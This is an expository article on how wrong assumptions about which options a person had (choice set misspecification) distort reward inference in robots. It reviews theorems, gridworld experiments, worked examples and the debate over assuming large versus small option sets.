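With the Boltzmann formula, the machine learns too much from a choice in a sparse region and too little from a choice in a crowded one. Bobu and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. For each demonstration, they repeated the inference with ten different random samples of alternative paths. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann formula when the samples contained up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, however, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

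With LESS, the inference also hardly changes when the machine wrongly adds an option that closely resembles one the person considered, because the two options share a weight. LESS does not protect against the dull pack of peanuts in this way, because that pack is quite unlike the one the shopper saw.

### When small errors stay small

The choice set is one part of a human model, a rule for how a person with a given reward function will behave. Every such model is somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward.

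They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the person's action and the probability the model gives it. When the model adds a single option, every real option loses the same share of its probability, so the divergence is $-\ln(1 - P(a \mid r^*, C_R))$, where $a$ is the added option and $r^*$ is the true reward function. An added option that the person would have taken 1 per cent of the time gives a divergence of 0.01, while the dull pack gives 2.1 for a shopper who likes value. An omitted option makes the divergence infinite, because the model gives probability zero to something the person sometimes does.

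The reassuring theorem in the paper bounds the error in the reward by the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \leq \frac{2}{\kappa} \, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred weights $\tilde{\theta}$ and the true weights $\theta^*$. On the right is the divergence between the person's true behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde{\pi}$, both taken at the true weights and averaged over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. Two conditions have to hold:

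- Exactly one set of weights fits the data best under the true model.
- Under both models, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the weights change, everywhere by at least a constant $\kappa > 0$. This is strong log-concavity.

Hong and colleagues explain that, intuitively, the log-concavity condition means that an action that has become less attractive as a weight rises must not become attractive again as the weight rises further. They also give a small navigation problem in which this fails.

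Neither condition holds in the peanut example. With only one pack in view, every set of weights gives the purchase a probability of 1, so no set fits best and the likelihood is flat. More generally, the theorem is least useful when the true choice set is so small that the person's choices reveal little about their preferences.

The same paper proves a worst-case result for actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a joystick. For any assumed model, any data and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than the tolerance, but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by adding an extra liking for tiny ranges around exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and in their experiments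 the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model improved. One experiment used a model of human play built from ten people's attempts at a Moon-landing game and the others used simulated biases such as short-sightedness, but none varied the choice set.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found larger effects. They simulated several kinds of irrational person and compared a robot that knew which kind it was observing with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption damaged inference far more than the irrationality did. One of their examples closely resembles a choice set error. A short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond their planning horizon, and the robot infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement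 Learning* that the same study found the error falls as the model becomes more accurate.

### Guarantees that hold for every reward function

In the earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate asked which errors a machine can tolerate with unlimited data and no restriction on the candidate reward functions. They call a model robust to an error if the machine is still certain to learn a reward function equivalent to the true one, and they use two standards of equivalence.

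The stricter standard requires the learned reward function to rank all policies (rules for how to act in every situation) in the same order as the true reward function does. By this standard, a machine that assumes Boltzmann choice can tolerate only one error, a wrong value of $\beta$. A wrong $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards but doesn't change how they rank policies.

The looser standard requires only that the inferred reward make the same policies optimal as the true reward. The Boltzmann model meets this standard for any person who takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. A person who fails to notice a mediocre option breaks only the first requirement, and Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to handle that. A person who fails to notice the best option also breaks the second, so the guarantee no longer holds.

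Neither standard distinguishes a small error from a large one, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces both with a distance between reward functions. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate criticise the distance that Hong and colleagues use because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

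That possibility also explains the most general negative result. If the predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does in the Boltzmann model, then limiting the error in behaviour, however tightly, cannot guarantee that the distance between the true and inferred reward functions stays below any given value less than 1. For example, if $\beta = 2$, a person picks an option 50.5 per cent of the time when it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it is worse by 0.01. An error of one percentage point in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The result assumes that the candidates include every reward function of some fixed overall size, and that the measure of error in behaviour treats nearly equal probabilities as close.

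Two further theorems show that the machine can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large, if it is even slightly wrong about the probabilities of each action's outcomes or the rate at which the person discounts the future. The theorem about probabilities covers any model whose predictions stay the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected total. The theorem about discounting has a similar condition, and the standard models meet both. The discounting theorem also requires that actions make some difference to what happens next.

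Suppose pressing a lever leads to outcome A 51 per cent of the time and to B otherwise, but the machine models the two outcomes as equally likely. If a reward function gives 1,000 to A and −1,000 to B, the machine calculates the lever's expected reward as 0, so it can't distinguish this reward function from one that gives 0 to both outcomes. With the true probabilities, the lever's expected reward is 20.

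These theorems bear on choice sets because a machine can make either kind of mistake when it assumes a person had an option they lacked. It may think a locked door is open, and so be wrong about what the person's actions lead to, or it may not realize that the person hasn't noticed an open door, and so be wrong about how the person chooses. But the theorems rule out guarantees that cover all reward functions, including contrived ones like the lever's, and they don't show that the typical error is large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a shorter list of candidates might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward function is on it. Even with a short list, though, a wrong choice set can mislead a machine, as it did the robot in the peanut example, which had only two candidates, one of them correct.

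A more recent method, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), drops the formula for choice probabilities. The user states the most reward each demonstrator could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour, and the machine keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator loses more than their stated limit. Kim and colleagues prove that two standard methods, one of them related to the Boltzmann model, can keep a fixed error even when some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, and that their own method does not.

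A machine can allow for options a person missed if it assumes a generous limit on how much reward the person's choice may lose. Suppose a shopper buys the flashy pack without noticing the better-value one. If the shopper likes value, this purchase loses 1 unit of reward. With a limit of 0, the machine rules out "likes value" after a single purchase. With a limit of 1, it keeps both hypotheses about what the shopper likes and correctly learns nothing from the purchase.

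## Which errors in the choice set do the most harm?

Some wrong choice sets barely affect what a machine does, because the reward it infers still leads to the same action. Others lead it to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues sorted the possible errors into five classes and used a simulated robot to compare the harm from each.

### The five classes

Each class has a letter and a number. The letter depends on the best option, $c^*$, which is whichever option in either set has the highest reward under the person's true reward function. A means that both sets contain $c^*$, and B means that only the assumed set $C_R$ contains it, so the person never had it or never considered it. The number describes how the sets overlap:

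- **1:** $C_R$ is only part of the true set $C_H$.
- **2:** $C_R$ contains all of $C_H$ and something more.
- **3:** The sets share some options, but each has at least one that the other lacks.

Suppose a commuter knows two ways to get to work, by train or on foot, and takes the train because they want a quick journey. There is also a tram, which is faster than the train, and a river boat, which is as slow as walking, but the commuter has never noticed either. A robot tries to work out whether the commuter wants speed or enjoys a long journey. If they want speed, the tram has reward 1, the train 0, and the walk and the boat −1 each. If they enjoy a long journey, each reward has the opposite sign.

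The table gives an example of each class, with $\beta = 2$ and even odds at the start. The true set is {train, walk} in every row.

| Class | Assumed set | The robot's error | Probability it gives to "wants speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct set | Train, walk | None | 88% |
| A1 | Train | Omits the walk | 50% |
| A2 | Train, walk, boat | Adds the boat | 93% |
| A3 | Train, boat | Omits the walk, adds the boat | 88% |
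| B2 | Train, walk, tram | Adds the tram | 50% |
| B3 | Train, tram | Omits the walk, adds the tram | 12% |

In the A2 row, the error helps. The robot wrongly assumes that the commuter considered the boat, and concludes that the commuter prefers the train to the boat. This conclusion is true, because the commuter would have rejected the boat for being slow. In the B2 row, the robot also draws a false conclusion, that the commuter prefers the train to the tram, and this exactly cancels what it learned from the rejected walk. In the B3 row, the robot draws only the false conclusion.

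There is no class B1, because in the B classes $C_R$ is only part of $C_H$ and so can't contain an option that $C_H$ lacks. Freedman and colleagues also leave out cases where only $C_H$ contains the best option. They assume the person always picks the best option available, so in these cases the robot would see the person choose an option outside $C_R$. It would then detect that its set was wrong, and should fall back on a safe default behaviour. For the same reason, they consider only cases in which $C_R$ contains the person's actual choice, so the two sets always share at least one option.

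This reasoning is less convincing when people make mistakes. If the commuter knew about the tram but absent-mindedly boarded the train, a robot that had left the tram out of its choice set would see nothing unusual.

A robot can't tell which class its own error belongs to, because the class depends on the reward it is trying to infer. When the shopper sees only the flashy pack of peanuts and the robot assumes they saw both packs, the error is A2 if the shopper likes flashy packaging and B2 if they like value. A designer can influence the number in the label by making $C_R$ larger or smaller, but the letter depends on what the person wants and which options they had.

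### Why B3 can reverse the inference

The robot's inference is most misleading when the person's choice is the worst option in $C_R$. In A1, A2 and A3, the person picks $c^*$, and nothing in $C_R$ is better, so their choice can be the worst only if every option in $C_R$ is equally good. In B2, $C_R$ contains something better than the person's choice, but it also contains everything they rejected, so their choice isn't the worst in $C_R$ if they rejected at least one worse option.

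In B3, $C_R$ also contains something better than the person's choice, but it can leave out all the options they rejected. For example, the commuter took the train, the better of their two options, but the robot's set contains only the train and something better.

The Boltzmann formula shows why this is so damaging. Let $r^*$ be the true reward function, and let $-r^*$ be its opposite, which gives every option the same number with the sign changed. If $C_R$ has $n$ options and the person's choice $c$ is the worst of them under $r^*$, then it is the best of them under $-r^*$. The worst option in a set never has more than an equal share of the probability, and the best never has less, so

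$$P(c \mid r^*, C_R) \leq \frac{1}{n} \leq P(c \mid -r^*, C_R)$$

The choice is therefore evidence for $-r^*$ over $r^*$ at any positive $\beta$, unless all the options are equally good. In the A classes, $c$ is the best option in $C_R$ under $r^*$, so both inequalities are reversed and the evidence favours $r^*$. In B2, the evidence can favour either reward.

Freedman and colleagues note one exception to B2, the case where the person had only one option. An example is the shopper who likes value but sees only the flashy pack. $C_R$ contains all of $C_H$, but the shopper had no worse pack to reject, so the inference reverses, as it can in B3.

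Freedman and colleagues illustrate the difference between B2 and B3 with a simulated person who dislikes both lava and long routes. The person can choose between two poor routes and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. In the B2 version, the robot's set contains both routes and a few others, including shorter ones that cross the same amount of lava. The robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but wrongly infers that they like long routes. In the B3 version, the chosen route is the longest in the robot's set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes both lava and long routes.

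### The gridworld experiment

The main experiment used four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every square has a lava level between 0 and 1, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. The robot starts in the top left corner and moves one square at a time, including diagonally, until it reaches the goal or has taken 35 steps. The reward combines a weight for lava, a weight for the goal, and a constant penalty for each step. The robot knows that the goal has a weight of 2, but it has to infer the other two values. It begins by giving equal probability to every candidate set of weights, including the true one.

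For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of sets in each world, which gave 24 pairs per class. They drew both sets from the shortened list of possibly optimal routes described earlier. They discarded duplicate pairs, and pairs in which $C_R$ didn't contain the person's choice.

The simulated person then demonstrated the best route in $C_H$. The robot interpreted this demonstration twice, once using $C_H$ and once using $C_R$. Each time, it averaged the candidate weights according to its posterior and planned the best route for that average.

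Regret is the true reward of the route the robot plans using the correct choice set minus the true reward of the route it plans using the wrong one. The baseline is a robot that knows the person's options but may still be wrong about the reward. Regret is negative when the wrong set leads to a better route than the correct set does.

The researchers also measured how the wrong set changed the robot's certainty. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and a robot that is sure of its answer has low entropy. Let $B_H$ be the posterior from the correct set and $B_R$ the posterior from the wrong one. The entropy change is

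$$\Delta H = H(B_H) - H(B_R)$$

The value is positive when the wrong choice set made the robot more certain than it should have been, and negative when it made the robot less certain.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest regret | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.040 | 0.49 | – | Mean 0.256 |
| A2 | −0.040 | 0.49 | – | Mean −0.256 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 and 1.17 | Median above 0 |
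| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 and 1.64 | Median below 0 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 and 24.73 | Overlaps with all the other classes |

The median regret was 0 in every class. Freedman and colleagues take this to mean that the error was often too small to change the robot's route. The best route for one set of weights is often the best for slightly different weights, so a robot can be somewhat wrong about the reward and still take the best route.

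When the robot's route does change, the size of the loss differs between classes. Mean regret was about nine times as high in B3 as in B2. In the worst B3 case the robot lost 24.7, which is more than 12 times the value of reaching the goal. A robot that has learned to value both lava and long routes has an incentive to stay in the lava until its 35 steps run out. But B3 isn't always harmful, and in at least one case the wrong choice set led to a better route than the correct set did.

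These averages are imprecise. The worst B3 case alone accounts for half of the B3 mean. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of 24 gives a standard error of about 1.3 for B3 and 0.13 for B2, so both means are less than two standard errors above zero. The cases also come from just four worlds, so they aren't fully independent. The better reason to worry about B3 is that it can make the person's choice look like the worst one available, and the experiment shows that the resulting loss can be very large.

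The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, down to the standard deviations. Two independent random samples would almost never match this closely, so the A2 pairs were presumably the A1 pairs with the two sets swapped. The experiment therefore has one sample for the two classes, and its mean regret is less than half a standard error from zero. The published quartiles don't help, because for both classes the lower quartile of regret is printed as larger than the upper one. These results only weakly support the researchers' statement that regret "tends to be negative" in A2, which is part of their argument for assuming a large choice set.

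The entropy results are also puzzling because they are the opposite of what happens in the commuter example, where the A1 robot is less certain than it should be and the A2 robot is more certain. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) derive the same pattern as in the commuter example, for a person who always picks the best option they have.

### A test with a realistic blind spot

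Real people's blind spots aren't random, so Freedman and colleagues also tested a fifth gridworld, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot's set contained all of the person's options plus one route that would have suited the person better, so the error belongs to B2.

The regret of 0.666 was nearly three times the B2 average in the main experiment but well below the B2 maximum. The result comes from a single world built to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from it how much harm this kind of blind spot usually does.

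The entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was less certain than it would have been with the correct choice set. This uncertainty did not limit the damage, because the robot planned for the average weights regardless of how widely the posterior was spread. Uncertainty would help only if the robot responded to it, for example by asking a question or choosing a route acceptable under many candidate reward functions.

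### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a wrong choice set does no harm on average. Suppose that a random process draws two sets from a master list, one to be the person's true set and the other to be the robot's assumed set. Their Theorem 1 requires two conditions:

- **Symmetry:** The process is equally likely to draw a pair of sets in either order. For any sets $X$ and $Y$, the case where $C_H = X$ and $C_R = Y$ is as likely as the case where $C_H = Y$ and $C_R = X$.
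- **Same choice:** In every pair, the person would pick the same option from either set.

If both hold, the expected regret is zero. The proof is short. Let $R(C, c)$ be the true reward the robot earns when it interprets the choice $c$ using the set $C$ and then acts on its conclusion. Then

$$\text{Regret}(C_H = X,\, C_R = Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c)$$

If the sets trade places, the person still picks $c$, so

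$$\text{Regret}(C_H = Y,\, C_R = X) = R(Y, c) - R(X, c)$$

The second regret is the negative of the first. The two cases are equally likely, so the average regret over all pairs is zero.

In the commuter example, suppose the person compared the train with walking, but the robot assumes that only the train was available. The robot gives "wants speed" a probability of 50 per cent when it should give 88. If instead the person knew only about the train and the robot assumes they rejected walking, it gives 88 per cent when it should give 50. The person wants speed in both cases, so the second error raises the probability of the true preference by exactly as much as the first lowers it.

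The theorem applies to any method of interpreting a choice because its proof doesn't use the Boltzmann formula. Freedman and colleagues note that the proof also works for any measure that changes sign when you swap the sets, including the entropy change.

Swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so with symmetric sampling the expected regret for A3 alone should be zero. The measured mean of −0.001 fits this well. The entropy change should also be symmetric around zero, but its median in A3 was positive. With 24 cases, this could be chance.

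The proof applies only if the person would pick the same option $c$ from either set. This excludes B2 and B3, the two classes with the highest mean regret, because in both the person would have picked $c^*$ from the robot's set. It also excludes most people who choose with some randomness, since a Boltzmann-rational person may pick different options even from the same set.

Symmetry is also unlikely in practice. A robot might assume that a person chose dinner from 1,000 dishes when the person considered only three. The theorem applies only if the reverse error is just as likely, with the person considering 1,000 dishes and the robot assuming three. A designer who lists every feasible option will nearly always make $C_R$ too large, so the errors that would cancel the resulting regret will be rare.

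Even when both conditions hold, the theorem describes only an average over many different errors. Regret in individual A3 cases ranged from −1.11 to 1.17. A household robot that assumes the same wrong choice set every day repeats the same error, so there is no reason to expect its losses to cancel out.

### How far the results apply outside the simulation

The experiment had the same number of cases in each class, so it measures how much harm each kind of error does when it happens, not how often it happens. B3 requires the robot to make two mistakes at once, adding an option better than the person's choice and leaving out one the person considered. A shopping service could do both if it compared a purchase in a village shop with its online catalogue. The catalogue might list better products that the shop didn't stock and lack the inferior ones that the shopper passed over. A robot that assumes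 the person considered every feasible route would make the first mistake but not the second, so its errors would be A2 or B2.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random isn't realistic, and say they plan to base them on actual human biases. The master list is also a limitation, because every route on it is the best possible under some candidate reward function. The experiment therefore simulates missing options but not clumsy execution. For example, someone steering a robot arm with an awkward joystick may produce a path that isn't ideal under any sensible reward function.

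The simulation left out other difficulties. The robot's candidates included the true weights, and the simulated person never made a mistake. The robot saw only one demonstration for each pair of choice sets. A real robot might watch someone for months, and a B3 error would compound over that time, as the peanut robot's did.

The experiment covered only demonstrations. The five classes also apply to corrections, off switches and proxy rewards, because they refer only to the two choice sets and the best option, but the amount of regret could be quite different. With an off switch, for example, the person usually has just two options, to press it or to do nothing. If the robot assumes that the person had both options, and they did, there is no error. But if the person couldn't reach the switch, they could only do nothing, and the robot will wrongly take this as approval. If they wanted to stop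 the robot, this is the B2 exception again, because their only real option is also the worst in the assumed set.

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of the five classes with real people or in larger tasks. Jonnavittula and Losey, who cite the experiment, came closest with a user study, but their study compared a method that assumes a small choice set with existing methods. Hong and colleagues used demonstrations from real people, and *Human irrationality* includes a simulated car as well as grids, but both papers are about other errors in the model of the person.

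*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) found that people's feedback can reflect mistaken beliefs about how an environment works, and that standard methods may interpret these beliefs as preferences. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) cites the choice set results as evidence that reward learning is very sensitive to wrong assumptions about feedback. It studies which of several people a machine should ask when some are more reliable or more expensive to consult than others.

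To repeat the experiment with real people, researchers would need to know which options each person had considered. In the gridworlds, the researchers knew $C_H$ because they had generated it. With people, they would have to restrict the options or ask participants what had come to mind, as Morris and colleagues did with dinners.

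## Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Designers rarely know which options a person had, so they have to choose whether to risk assuming too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set. Jonnavittula and Losey, in a paper they revised in 2021, argue for a small one. They say a robot overestimates the person if its assumed set $C_R$ contains all of the person's actual set $C_H$ and more, and underestimates them if $C_R$ contains only part of $C_H$.

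### The argument for a large set

Freedman and colleagues tentatively favour assuming a large choice set, which "may lead to more benign misspecification". Of their five classes, B3 produced the largest losses, and it occurs only when $C_R$ leaves out something the person considered. A larger $C_R$ makes this less likely, and makes it more likely that any error is A2, where the mean regret was slightly negative.

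A longer list also makes B2 more likely, because it may include good options that the person didn't have. A designer who lists only part of $C_H$ always makes an A1 error if the person picks their best option and the list includes it. The mean regrets for A1, A2 and B2 in the gridworlds imply that overestimating leads to less regret than underestimating only if fewer than about 30 per cent of the overestimates are B2, though those averages are too noisy to fix a real threshold. Still, the argument for large sets depends on how often people can reach the best option.

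### The coffee cup

Jonnavittula and Losey study assistive robot arms, whose users often can't carry out the best option. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to teach an arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm has many joints to coordinate, and even their best attempt spills 75 per cent of the coffee.

The robot considers two hypotheses: the person wants to keep the cup upright, or wants to spill the coffee. If it assumes they could have produced any result from a full cup to an empty one, it infers that they wanted to spill, because their demonstration spills more than most of those alternatives. For example, if the alternatives are evenly spaced, the reward is plus or minus the fraction spilled, and $\beta = 5$, one demonstration makes the robot 92 per cent confident that the person wants to spill.

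If the robot instead assumes that the person could only have done what they did or tipped the cup over completely, then with the same $\beta$ it becomes 78 per cent confident that they want the cup upright. This robot can learn to carry coffee better than the person did, whereas a robot that assumes the person could have done anything tends to copy the spill.

### Three propositions about a perfect chooser

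To prove general results, Jonnavittula and Losey assume that the person always takes the best option in $C_H$ and that the robot models them this way, which corresponds to $\beta \to \infty$. They also assume that $C_R$ contains the person's choice $c$ and that no two options have exactly the same reward. Each candidate reward function then gives $c$ a probability of 1 if it ranks $c$ above everything else in $C_R$, and 0 otherwise. The robot eliminates the candidates that give $c$ a probability of 0.

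"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" compares the entropy of the robot's posterior with that of an ideal learner that knows the human's true choice set, $C_H$. It calls an overconfident robot risk-seeking and an overcautious one risk-averse.

Overestimating the person's options makes the robot risk-seeking, and underestimating them makes it risk-averse (Proposition 1). A candidate reward function that ranks the person's choice $c$ first in a large set also ranks it first in any smaller set that contains $c$. A robot that assumes too many options therefore keeps the same candidates as the ideal learner or fewer, and one that assumes too few keeps the same candidates or more. If the remaining candidates are equally probable, having fewer of them means lower entropy.

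This last step requires a uniform prior, which Jonnavittula and Losey use in the coffee example but don't list among their assumptions. If three candidates have prior probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and an added option eliminates the most likely one, the robot assigns 50 per cent to each of the other two and is less certain than before.

In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's options learns the wrong reward (Proposition 2). Suppose $C_R$ contains an added option that is better than $c$ under the true reward function. The robot then expects a person with that reward function to choose the added option, so it rules out the true reward function when the person chooses $c$. If exactly one wrong candidate ranks $c$ first in $C_R$, the robot gives that candidate a probability of 1. Later demonstrations can't undo this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of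 zero.

By Proposition 3, a robot that assumes too few options learns nothing in the worst case. The person's choice $c$ is the best option in their true choice set $C_H$, so it is also the best in any subset of $C_H$ that contains it. The robot therefore never rules out the true reward function. The least informative subset is $\{c\}$. Every candidate reward function ranks a lone option first, so the posterior stays equal to the prior.

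Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people who make mistakes. One crossed a lava field but could see only a short distance. Others balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft with slow reactions, or steered three race cars but could control only one at a time. Across a range of $\beta$ values, robots that assumed people could do anything were more confident than the ideal learner, and robots that used small sets were less confident. These tasks restricted the person in the way the theory describes, so they don't show what happens when someone can reach the best option.

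### The two recommendations in one example

Suppose a person dislikes lava, but the only routes open to them cross 8 or 9 squares of it. They take the route with 8. The robot considers two hypotheses, that the reward is minus the number of lava squares ("dislikes lava") or plus that number ("likes lava"). It starts from even odds and uses $\beta = 0.5$. With the correct set, it calculates

$$P(\text{dislikes lava} \mid 8, \{8, 9\}) = \frac{e^{-4}/(e^{-4} + e^{-4.5})}{e^{-4}/(e^{-4} + e^{-4.5}) + e^{4}/(e^{4} + e^{4.5})} \approx 0.62$$

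The table gives the result for other assumed sets.

| Assumed set | Class | "Dislikes lava" | "Likes lava" |
|---|---|---|---|
| {8, 9} | Correct | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| {8} | A1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {8, 9, 12} | A2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| {8, 9, 2, 1} | B2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| {8, 2, 1} | B3 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The B3 set gives the worst result, as Freedman and colleagues would expect. Restoring the missing route, as they advise, turns B3 into B2, but the robot is still 95 per cent confident in the wrong answer. So a set that contains all the person's real options is still unsafe if it also contains good options the person didn't have.

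Restoring the 9 has so little effect because it is only slightly worse than the 8. If the person had instead rejected a route with 20 squares of lava, the set {8, 20, 2, 1} would make the robot 88 per cent confident that they dislike lava. A large set can outweigh the harm from unreachable options, but only if it also contains options much worse than the person's choice.

The example also shows that a small set isn't necessarily an underestimate. The set {8, 2, 1} is smaller than {8, 9, 2, 1} and gives a worse result. Proposition 3 applies only if every option in the assumed set was available to the person, so a designer who shortens a list of feasible routes without checking which ones the person could take can't rely on it.

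The routes with 1 and 2 squares do so much harm because they make a sensible choice look like a bad mistake. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that if a person's choice is worse than the best option in the assumed set by an amount $g$, that choice has a probability of at most $e^{-\beta g}$ under the true reward function. Here $g$ is 7, so the bound is about 0.03. Their simulations varied $\beta$ but not the choice set, and overestimating $\beta$ did more damage than underestimating it.

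With {8, 9, 2, 1}, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 cuts the robot's confidence in "likes lava" from 95 to 65 per cent. The robot still favours the wrong answer, but a smaller amount of good evidence could now correct it.

### Where should a long list stop?

The advice to assume a large set leaves open how large. Suppose the designer of the lava robot lists one route for every whole number of lava squares from 0 to $N$. The person still picks 8, and $\beta$ is again 0.5. The sums in the two Boltzmann formulas then simplify, and the odds that the person dislikes lava are

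$$\frac{P(\text{dislikes lava} \mid 8)}{P(\text{likes lava} \mid 8)} = e^{(N - 16)/2}$$

If the list stops at 12, the robot is 12 per cent confident that the person dislikes lava. If it stops at 16, the robot learns nothing, and if it stops at 20, the robot is 88 per cent confident. In effect, the robot checks whether 8 is above or below the middle of the list. The same comparison misled the coffee robot, because spilling 75 per cent is above the middle of a range from 0 to 100.

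A designer can therefore get the right answer from a large set by listing enough terrible routes, even if the person never considered any of them. But the same list would mislead the robot about someone who likes lava but could reach at most 8 squares of it.

### Leaving options out can also mislead

If the robot treats the person as a perfect chooser, Proposition 3 suggests that underestimating the person's options does no harm beyond losing information. With a finite $\beta$, a candidate reward function gains more probability the further it rates the person's choice above the alternatives, so a false reward function can gain more than the true one.

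Suppose the person dislikes lava and has three routes.

| Route | Lava squares | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| P (chosen) | 8 | 20 |
| Q | 9 | 14 |
| R | 16 | 24 |

The robot compares two hypotheses, "dislikes lava" and "likes long routes", where the second makes the reward the number of steps. With $\beta = 0.5$ and all three routes in the set, it is 84 per cent confident that the person dislikes lava. If it leaves out R, its confidence drops to 40 per cent, below its initial 50 per cent. This happens because P has only slightly less lava than Q but is much longer, and the robot no longer counts the person's decision not to take R as evidence that they don't simply want a long walk.

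If the person takes P ten times in a row, the robot that omits R reaches odds of about 70 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. It goes wrong partly because it expects more mistakes than this person makes. Someone who really chose with $\beta = 0.5$ would pick Q in 38 per cent of their choices between P and Q, and the robot would eventually learn from those choices that they don't like long routes.

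In economics, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that wrongly adding options to a logit model makes its estimates unreliable even with unlimited data, but Daniel McFadden showed in 1978 that a subset of the true options can be enough. The standard formula works if the rule for selecting the subset is equally likely to produce it whichever of its members the person chose. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, found that some of the subsets they had proposed violate this condition. A robot that builds its list of options around whatever the person just did can easily violate it too.

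### Do extra options make a robot more confident or less?

The two papers also seem to disagree about how assuming extra options affects a robot's confidence. Proposition 1 implies that it makes the robot overconfident, but Freedman and colleagues found that robots which assumed extra options in the gridworlds were mostly underconfident. For A2, at least three quarters of the entropy changes were −0.115 or lower.

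Adding options leaves the posterior unchanged if each new option has the same probability under every candidate reward function. The number of alternatives therefore can't explain why a longer list leaves the robot less sure, although one forum post, *Introduction to Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggests that it does.

What matters is which candidate loses more likelihood. Suppose the person picks a route with 1 square of lava, the only other route has 8, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The robot is 97 per cent confident that they dislike lava. The next table shows what happens when it wrongly adds a third route. (Lava levels in the gridworlds can be fractions, so a route can have a total of 1.2.)

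| Assumed set | Confidence in "dislikes lava" |
|---|---|
| {1, 8} (correct) | 97% |
| {1, 1.2, 8} | 95% |
| {1, 8, 12} | 99.6% |

Two A2 errors can have opposite effects on the robot's certainty. Adding the 1.2 route lowers the likelihood of "dislikes lava" by 47 per cent, because someone who dislikes lava and makes mistakes would often take that route by accident. It lowers the likelihood of "likes lava" by only 3 per cent. Since "dislikes lava" was the leading hypothesis, the robot becomes less certain. Adding the 12 route mainly lowers the likelihood of "likes lava", so the robot becomes more certain.

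A perfect chooser would never take the 1.2 route by mistake, so the drop in confidence disappears as $\beta$ grows. The gridworld robots used a fixed $\beta$, whose value Freedman and colleagues don't report, so their underconfidence is compatible with Proposition 1. Near-duplicate routes are one possible cause. If so, the effect should shrink when the experiment is repeated with a higher $\beta$, or with the LESS model, in which similar routes share their weight.

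### Which advice fits which situation?

Assuming a large set of options is better when the person could probably reach the best one. An experienced operator with precise controls could usually do what they wanted, so they would have rejected most of the options a designer adds. Counting those options as rejected helps the robot learn faster.

If the person is a beginner, has a disability that limits their control of the robot, or is using an awkward joystick, they often lacked the good options. Assuming a small set of options is then safer, especially if a confident mistake would be harmful. A robot that wrongly infers that its user wants to spill hot coffee could scald someone, while one that is still uncertain can ask or leave the cup where it is.

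A robot that plans for its average weights, as the gridworld robots did, doesn't have this protection. With {8}, the lava robot's average weight on lava is zero, so it would take the shortest route even through lava.

Assuming too few options also slows learning. Suppose a person can choose between routes with 8, 9 and 12 squares of lava and always takes the one with 8. A robot that knows all three options is 85 per cent confident after one demonstration that the person dislikes lava. A robot that assumes only the routes with 8 and 9 exist needs four demonstrations to become that confident. The delay matters little for a household robot that watches its owner every day, but participants in the user study by Jonnavittula and Losey gave only three to five demonstrations of each task.

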